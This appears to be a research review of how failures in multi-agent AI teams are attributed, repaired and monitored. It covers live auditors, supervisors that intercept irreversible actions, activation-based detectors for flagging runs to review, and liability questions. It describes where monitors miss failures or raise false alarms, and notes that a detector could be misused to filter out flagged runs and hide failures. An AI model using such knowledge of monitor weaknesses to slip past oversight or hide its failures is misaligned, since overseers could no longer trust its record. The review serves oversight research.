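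*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) studies agents whose tools malfunction. After a failure, the agent either learns what is wrong with its tools or gets ten more rounds without a hint. The paper concludes that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, because agents that know the problem can often recover. Without the hint, agents retried the same tool after a failure in 44% to 76% of runs. However, the hint was always correct, so the experiment measures the value of a perfect diagnosis.

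### Feedback from AgenTracer-8B

*AgenTracer* tests whether its trained model, AgenTracer-8B, can help agent teams do better. After a failed run, the model reads the trace without seeing the correct answer, and the team is given the model's reasoning to use in its next attempt. The experiment ran for three rounds and used three teams (MetaGPT, MaAS and OWL Workforce) and tasks from GAIA, HumanEval+ (programming) and MATH-500 (maths).

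The reported gains range from 4.8% (OWL on GAIA) to 14.2% (MaAS on MATH-500). The comparison methods were Self-Refine and CRITIC, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the team's work. CRITIC lowered MaAS's accuracy on GAIA by 4.9% in the second round and 5.5% in the third.

All three methods had the same number of rounds, but the paper doesn't report results for plain retries. Beating Self-Refine and CRITIC is weak evidence that the feedback helped more than plain retries would have, because similar kinds of feedback did worse than plain retries in Luan and colleagues' tests. The gain from plain retries would depend on whether the teams retried only the tasks they had failed, which the paper leaves unclear. If they had done so and kept their successes, no method could have lowered their accuracy. CRITIC did lower it, so the teams probably also repeated tasks they had already solved. In that case,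 plain retries would have left accuracy roughly unchanged, and most of the gain came from the feedback.

MaAS gained the most, which is also encouraging because it supplied no runs for AgenTracer-8B's training. But the feedback contains a page of reasoning as well as an agent and a step. The model finds the labelled step in only about a fifth of the hand-crafted Who&When runs, so the teams may have benefited from general observations about their work even when the attribution was wrong. Giving them the same text with a different agent and step would test this.

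### Hints for coding agents

In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) controlled the budget of the second attempt more tightly. Their system diagnoses coding runs, mostly by single agents that repair software or work in a terminal. It converts the files from a run into a uniform list of steps, then arranges the steps in a tree. A step that changes the code or its environment opens a new branch, while a step that only inspects something stays on the current one. A language model searches the tree for the stage where the run went wrong and lists the faulty steps in that stage.

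With GPT-5, CodeTracer reached a precision of 45.0%, a recall of 51.5% and a reported macro-F1 of 48.0%. The same model had a reported macro-F1 of 18.8% when it read the raw log. Li and colleagues define macro-F1 as the average of the F1 scores of individual runs, but both macro-F1 scores match an F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. The average over runs can't be higher than that and is probably lower.

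Li and colleagues then gave each diagnosis to the model that had failed, as a hint at the start of a new attempt with the same step and token limits as the first. The success rate rose with every model they tested. The limits exclude the diagnosis itself, which took another 5,200 to 8,400 tokens on average. The greater uncertainty is how much of the improvement came from the hints. Every original run had failed, so some would probably succeed on a second attempt even without a hint, and they don't clearly describe a control for this.

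Letting an agent run longer is a poor substitute for attribution. GPT-5 solved 45.5% of its tasks within 20 iterations and 47.1% within 40, but no more with 150. Agents that had committed to a wrong idea early tended to spend the extra iterations on redundant exploration.

*AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, describes an open-source toolkit that follows a similar cycle. The toolkit detects a failure, attributes it, proposes a recovery and runs the agent again. Its diagnostic component, DeepDebug, forms an overview of the trace and then investigates over several turns.

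### Supplying what is missing

A team can also repair a run without identifying the step that caused the failure. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while the team is still running. The system uses the user's request and the team's code to list the results the task requires, the conditions each must meet, and which results depend on which. It checks each result as it arrives. If a result fails and the necessary inputs are available, Dittany corrects or repeats the action that produced it. Otherwise it changes the remaining plan, for example by adding a search for missing information.

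In one example, a user wants a family trip for at most $3,000. The team finds lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both offers are genuine, but together they cost $3,600. Dittany keeps the transport, which leaves $2,280 for lodging. None of the places already found meets the family's needs at that price, so Dittany adds another search, finds lodging for $1,980 and completes the plan at a total of $2,700.

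In the museum run, the required results would include an attendance figure for museum A from a 2023 source. If the researcher's source is in the trace, Dittany could detect that the figure is for 2022 and have the researcher search again, while keeping museum B's figure. It wouldn't have to decide whether the researcher or the verifier was responsible. This approach also suits omissions, where no single step went wrong. But the developer doesn't learn why the researcher chose the wrong year, and the next run may need the same repair.

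The evaluation covered 30 applications with 300 tasks each, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | 318 |
| Dittany | 84.8% | 375 |
| Dittany, changing only the plan | 69.2% | 451 |
| Dittany, correcting only single actions | 52.5% | 326 |
| Reflexion (the team retries with a written critique) | 63.5% | 495 |
| Iterative rollback (the team returns to an earlier checkpoint) | 58.2% | 431 |
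| AgentTether (a diagnosis of the trace guides the rerun) | 50.4% | 451 |
| SupervisorAgent (another agent monitors and corrects) | 48.4% | 495 |

Teams using Dittany solved 2,407 more tasks than unaided teams, a large improvement for a modest increase in token use, but the comparison again has no baseline of plain retries. Developers can also supply Dittany with checks and repair templates for their field, so its lead over the other methods may come partly from that knowledge.

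### Changing the team

Eight of the 30 applications account for about 80% of Dittany's net gain. Most of these eight failed nearly every time without repair. One, which analyses stocks, failed 292 of its 300 tasks, and in 279 of these it didn't meet the requirement for a volatility figure. Dittany rescued 276 of those 279, one run at a time. A developer who noticed the pattern could probably have prevented most of these failures by adding the calculation to the team's instructions once.

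*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* makes the same distinction between correcting an ongoing run and keeping an agent from repeating its mistake. To repair a run, a developer needs a correct diagnosis of that run, but Zhao and colleagues found that even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 miss the labelled step in at least half of short traces. To improve the team's design, a developer can instead add up the verdicts from many runs. These totals may identify the agent that causes the most failures even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

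Failures counted together should be instances of the same recurring problem. *ProbeAgent* (2026) therefore separates the explanation of a single failure from the description of a failure mode. For example, one run might fail because the agent computes a sum but stops before saving the required report. The broader description "stops after computing without delivering the required file" could also cover failures in database or spreadsheet tasks. To test whether the error recurs, ProbeAgent builds new tasks, validates them and runs the same agent on them. This guards against redesigning a team because of one unlucky run.

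*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full comparison with correct, generic and wrong diagnoses. Its system, DARC, works with single agents and diagnoses each family of tasks once, using failures during development. In ALFWorld, a household text game, agents chose invalid actions. In AppWorld, they lacked the procedures for using several apps together. In a financial task, they broke strict formatting rules. Each diagnosis determines which repairs DARC may use, and the chosen policy stays fixed during testing.

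| Tasks | No repair | Matching repair | Generic repair | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.1% | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld | not comparable | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Finance | 38.0% | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

The matching repair did best in all three, though the AppWorld differences could be due to chance. On the financial tasks, the mismatched repair was no better than doing nothing.

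The diagnosis helped only when combined with a repair based on it. On new ALFWorld tasks, agents that received just the diagnosis succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 39.6% for those without it. Adding matching instructions and a program that ranked the available actions and kept the best 12 raised the success rate to 90.3%. Much of the gain therefore came from the ranking program, which Wang and colleagues designed for this kind of task.

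A developer who changes a team's design should compare the old and new versions on fresh tasks. If the change raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, the comparison needs about 350 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, so a handful of rescued runs can't establish an improvement of that size.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose a judge blames the museum calculator because the wrong answer first appeared there, and the developer tells the calculator to question any surprising figure. The researcher still confuses the years, and the calculator now also sends back some correct figures. A misdirected repair of one failed run wastes little beyond time and tokens, unless the agents take irreversible actions. But changed instructions affect every later run, including those that would have succeeded.

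Existing measurements cover misdirected repairs more generally. When Dittany could correct only single actions, the teams solved 492 fewer tasks than they did without repair. Sun and colleagues don't explain the drop, but this version may have kept correcting agents when the problem was in their inputs. Even the full version failed on 431 of the 5,221 tasks that the unaided teams had solved, although variation between runs probably explains some of these failures.

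AgentTether's overall score is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues took its results for 25 applications from evaluations with different settings. On the five applications where they tested it in the same way as the others, it solved an average of 62.1% of tasks, compared with 68.6% without repair. It raised one travel planner's success rate from 33% to 90% but lowered a financial adviser's from 97% to 48%.

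In DARC's tests, restricting an agent's choices without regard to the problem hurt its performance. One prompting method solved 54.5% of the new ALFWorld tasks when the agent could choose from all available actions, but 25.4% when it could choose from only 12 random ones.

*SREGym* (2026) tests agents on individual repairs of cloud systems. After a correct diagnosis, the agents fixed the system in 68% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent. After a wrong diagnosis, their success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower. Part of this gap may arise because some failures are harder both to diagnose and to repair. The agents could recover from a wrong diagnosis by checking whether the problem persisted and trying something else. One agent averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

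A judge can also do harm by finding fault with a run that is going well. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* estimates the benefit of abandoning a coding run that has gone wrong and starting again with the remaining budget. Well-timed restarts raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the decisive step raises it to 56%, so small errors in timing may not matter much.

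This estimate assumes that the agent never abandons a run that would have succeeded. But the study's GPT-6 judges flagged eight of ten successful runs. An agent that followed them would restart about 35 of the 44 successes in every 100 runs. If a restart succeeded as often as a first attempt, the agent would lose about 20 of those successes, more than the 13 it could gain from well-timed restarts. The real loss would probably be smaller, because successful runs tend to involve easier tasks, on which restarts would succeed more often. Ten runs are also too few to measure the judges' false-alarm rate precisely.

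## What can attribution contribute to human oversight?

Someone who oversees agent teams could use attribution to get warnings during a run, to choose which finished runs to read, or to explain an incident afterwards. Most attribution methods help only with the explanation, because they start from runs already known to have failed. A warning system or a review queue has to work without that knowledge, so its false alarms matter as much as the failures it finds. If a judge's alarm goes to a person instead of triggering a restart, a false alarm takes up that person's time but leaves the agents' work intact.

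### Warnings during a run

*AgentForesight*, the study behind the AFTraj collection, trains a model to audit a run as it unfolds. After every step, the auditor either lets the team continue or raises an alarm that names an agent and a step. In the museum run, it should let the team continue after the orchestrator's plan and raise an alarm when the researcher reports 4.1 million, before the calculator uses the figure. The auditor can't see the later steps or the wrong final answer, both of which can help a judge that reads the finished trace.

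The auditor also needs successful runs to learn when there is no mistake to report. But a successful run may contain a mistake that a later agent repaired. The study therefore kept only runs with the right answer, no invalid tool calls and no steps that a language model judged to have strayed from their goal.

Training then turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into AgentForesight-7B in two stages. The first uses pairs of prompts that differ by one step. For the museum run, one prompt would end at step 1, where the right verdict is "continue", and the other at step 2, where the right verdict is an alarm naming the researcher. For a prompt x with right verdict v* and wrong verdict v, the loss is:

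L = −log σ(0.1 × [log(p(v*|x) / p₀(v*|x)) − log(p(v|x) / p₀(v|x))])

Here p₀ is the model's probability before training, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right verdict and halves the probability of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.63.

The second stage trains the model with GRPO. The reward is 1 when the model correctly raises no alarm and −1 when it raises a false alarm or misses an error. For a justified alarm, the reward is higher the closer the predicted step is to the labelled step, and higher still if the model names the correct agent.

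The main score, Exact-F1, combines the share of failures in which the auditor named the exact step with the share of its alarms that did so:

| Auditor | Maths | Coding | General agent tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 77.4 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 40.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 10.4 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 21.1 |

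AgentForesight-7B's main advantage is that it rarely interrupts a successful run. It raised an alarm in 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, AgentForesight-7B would raise about 23 false alarms and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 410. The two models are much closer at finding the faulty step, which AgentForesight-7B did in 59.5% of failures and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.0%.

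The 2.4% is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because the successful test runs had passed the strict filter. Successful runs with small, repaired mistakes would give the auditor more reason to raise an alarm. The lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also smaller on general agent tasks, which supplied most of the natural failures: 7 points, compared with 27 or more in maths and coding. The classifiers that Xu and Gao trained were much weaker on natural failures than on injected ones.

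On Who&When, the reported step-level accuracy is 57.7% for AgentForesight-7B and 38.1% for GPT-4.1, but these percentages seem to have different denominators. They fit 15 of 26 runs for AgentForesight-7B and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1, and other models' scores fit totals of 34, 41 and 43. The study probably counted only the runs in which each model raised an alarm. If so, AgentForesight-7B located about as many errors as GPT-4.1 but raised no alarm in many more of the failed runs. Who&When contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to test whether AgentForesight-7B also raises fewer false alarms.

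### How early can a warning come?

Zhao and colleagues tested how early a monitor could detect failure. In CatchBench, they trained classifiers on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, and on the whole run. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. On 376 software repairs, the classifier with the most information scored 0.81 after a quarter of the run and 0.82 at the end. This suggests that a monitor could detect most of the available signs of failure in the first quarter of a run.

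But a classifier that used only the size of the run scored 0.79 after a quarter of the run. Failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter, and a quarter of a short run is also short. The size of the first quarter therefore indicates the length of the whole run, which a live monitor can't know. Zhao and colleagues caution that a good score at 25% doesn't mean a monitor could raise an alarm at a known time. On 660 customer-service runs, where size was less informative, the best scores stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 from the first quarter to the end.

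They also altered the records of 82 successful software runs so that one step in each appeared to rely on an outdated version of a file. A simple detector measured how far back in the run each step's information came from and flagged the run if any of these distances was unusually large. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, it flagged 10 of the 82 altered runs and 5 of the 82 originals. A version that compared each step with earlier steps in the same run flagged 5 altered runs and 5 originals, so it did not distinguish between them.

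Zhao and colleagues treat this test only as a diagnostic, because a trivial check for the change they made to the records can find every altered step. The test covers one kind of fault and a few simple detectors, so it doesn't show that live detection is impossible.

### Stopping an action before it happens

A warning is more useful if someone can still prevent the damage. In the live version of ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis show a supervisor model a recorded run up to each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email. The supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it, but it can intervene only once per run, and it isn't told whether the run will fail. Canale and Soulis score the replacement by replay, as they do for corrections proposed after a run, but subtract five points for every intervention as a penalty for interrupting the agent.

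The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

| Supervisor | Gain in success rate on failing runs (points) | Interventions on successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

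Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, and all except GPT-6 Luna intervened in at most three of the 25 successful ones. The needless interventions did no measurable harm, because the agent usually still finished the task.

One possible confound is that supervisors could have recognised the style of a single model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones. To check this, Canale and Soulis added six successful runs from the weaker agents. The supervisors interrupted these runs less often than Qwen's successful runs (8% against 18%), whereas guessing from style would have led them to interrupt the weaker agents more often.

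Most of these runs were going to fail, though, which is far from ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash would rescue about 23 of them and interrupt about 76 runs that would have succeeded. GPT-6 Luna would rescue about 16 and interrupt about 300. The interruption rates are rough because they come from only 25 successful runs. Canale and Soulis also kept only runs whose outcome was stable on replay, so borderline runs could be harder to judge.

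Skill at explaining failures didn't always carry over to preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol read the same 62 runs afterwards, knowing that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, 14.5 more than its live interventions did. In 81% of the failing runs, its live intervention made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, and left the later decision to the agent, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early, and an agent that reads the right policy at the start can still apply it wrongly later. The other three supervisors tested both ways showed no clear difference between live interventions and later corrections, so the gap may be specific to this model.

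A person doing the supervisor's job would have to approve an average of 17 actions per run, and would probably stop reading them carefully. A supervisor model could instead send the person only the actions it would replace, and hold each one until the person decides.

### Choosing which finished runs to read

When nobody can stop a run in time, a person can still read it afterwards. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector to help choose which runs deserve that attention. It needs no labelled failures. It learns what the agent's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before each action, look like in successful runs. It then measures how far each step of a new run lies from that pattern:

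zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here hₜ is the list of d activations at step t, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over the successful runs. With only two activations, one 3 standard deviations from its mean and the other 1, the score would be √((9 + 1) / 2), or about 2.2. A run's score is the highest score among its steps.

On 660 customer-service runs, this score had a ROC-AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting steps and 0.55 for the distance between the run's text and that of successful runs. In a separate test, its ROC-AUC was only 0.62 on failures without any tool error, which a person is least likely to notice without help.

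A combined version adds the text distance and a check for tool errors. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, it flagged 63.2% of failed ones. If π is the share of runs that fail, the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged runs that really failed, is:

precision = 0.632π / (0.632π + 0.10(1 − π))

For 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Runs that fail | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Total to read | Precision |
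|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 32 | 95 | 127 | 0.25 |
| 10 (1%) | 6 | 99 | 105 | 0.06 |

If 50 runs fail, a reviewer would read 127 runs, about three good ones for every failed one, and would find 32 of the failures and miss 18. A random sample of 127 runs would contain only about six failures. If only 10 runs fail, the reviewer would read almost as many runs and find six of the failures.

A stricter threshold may be better. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag about 29 of the 50 failures and 48 good runs, so the reviewer would read about 50 fewer runs than at 10% and miss about three more failures. These rates are uncertain because the test had only 21 successful runs, so a 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to about two runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to rank runs for review instead of letting the detector replace the reviewer. A reviewer with time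 for 40 runs could start at the top of the ranking and also read a few low-ranked runs to get an idea of what the detector misses.

The reviewer shouldn't rely on the detector to find the mistake within a run, because its highest-scoring step was often not the one labelled as the mistake. The detector's baseline for a normal run also goes out of date when the agent changes, so a developer has to recalibrate it on new successful runs.

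Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use the same detector to hide failures. It takes little enough compute to score every run, so a company could drop the flagged runs instead of investigating them. In the example with 50 failures, dropping all 127 flagged runs would leave 873 runs with about 18 failures, raising the apparent success rate from 95% to 97.9% even though the agents had not improved. Naagarajan and Streif recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail so that anyone overseeing the system can see when someone removes or filters them.

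### When several companies supply the agents

After an incident, an investigator's main difficulty may be getting a complete record. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that this is especially hard when a team combines agents from several companies. Suppose company X supplies the museum team's orchestrator, which chooses company Y's researcher and company Z's verifier during the run. A tourism board that relied on the wrong figure would have dealt only with X and might not know that Y and Z were involved. X's records might show that Y's agent reported 4.1 million, but not which page that agent had read.

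Srinivasan notes that existing liability rules don't fit this arrangement well. Product liability for components is based on a manufacturer choosing the parts in advance, but here an agent chose them during the run. Rules that hold a principal responsible for an agent's acts require someone who authorised those acts. Courts can divide fault among several companies, but only with evidence of what each contributed. California's AB 316 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify how the bar applies when three companies' systems interact.

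The post proposes three remedies:

- **Handoff records** would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.
- **Verifiable agent identities** would connect each agent to its developer.
- **Liability rules** would specify how several developers share responsibility. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

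The handoff records would help attribution most directly. In TraceElephant, judges found more of the faulty steps when they could read what each agent had received as well as what it wrote. The liability rules could work even when attribution fails. If a court could hold each company responsible for the whole loss, the tourism board could recover its money without proving which agent erred, and the companies would have to divide the loss among themselves.

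### Who answers for the mistake?

Even a correct attribution doesn't identify the person or company that should answer for the failure. Business leaders disagree about who that is. The Wharton School's October 2026 report, *The Adaptive Advantage*, surveyed more than 1,000 of them about serious mistakes by AI. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter would hold the employee using the AI responsible, about a quarter that employee's manager, and about a quarter the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

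These answers are opinions about who should be responsible, not findings about actual incidents, but they suggest that many companies haven't settled the question in advance. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, study co-author Jeremy Korst said senior leaders most often told him they had never thought about it. In the same survey, 48% of managers let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect, 35% used it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks.

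One answer is to assign accountability based on authority instead of the trace. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that accountability follows ownership of the process, "not proximity to the mistake". On this view, the manager who approved the museum team's design is accountable for it, and an employee who checks one figure is accountable only for what that check could reveal. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of an expert panel thought that accountability for agents requires new management approaches. The 25% who disagreed warned that treating AI as exceptional could distract from the people and organisations responsible.

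### What the named step can hide

Sometimes the mistake is in the human instructions. Entrepreneur describes a large American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because the instructions contained an error, the AI wrongly told over 18,000 people within six hours that the company had refunded or cancelled their orders. The account comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, so it isn't a neutral investigation. But it shows a weakness of the usual attribution task, which requires a method to name an agent and a step. Here, the method would probably name the email agent and its first false message, although the agent was following its instructions.

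Attribution can also miss a fault in the team's design. Suppose the developer told the museum verifier to confirm that each figure has a source but didn't mention the year. The verifier follows these instructions and approves the wrong figure. The label would name the researcher or the verifier, depending on the benchmark's definition, but neither label would lead an investigator to the developer who wrote the incomplete instructions.

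An agent's own account isn't independent evidence either. If the researcher misread the page, it may sincerely report that 4.1 million is the figure for 2023. Judges still depend heavily on what agents write about their own actions, as Xu and Gao found when they removed the agent's reasoning from the household-game runs. A Mistral model that read Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service transcripts did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones, partly because both could end with the same polite handover. The database showed which tasks the agent had completed. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's explanation with records the agent didn't write, such as tool results, database changes and the mail server's log.

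The evidence for attribution also comes mostly from accidental mistakes in complete traces. Canale and Soulis, for example, state that their agents are not adversarial. Real incident records may lack another company's steps or the user's original request, and a method that must name a step will then choose from the steps that remain. An investigator must be able to conclude that the record is insufficient.
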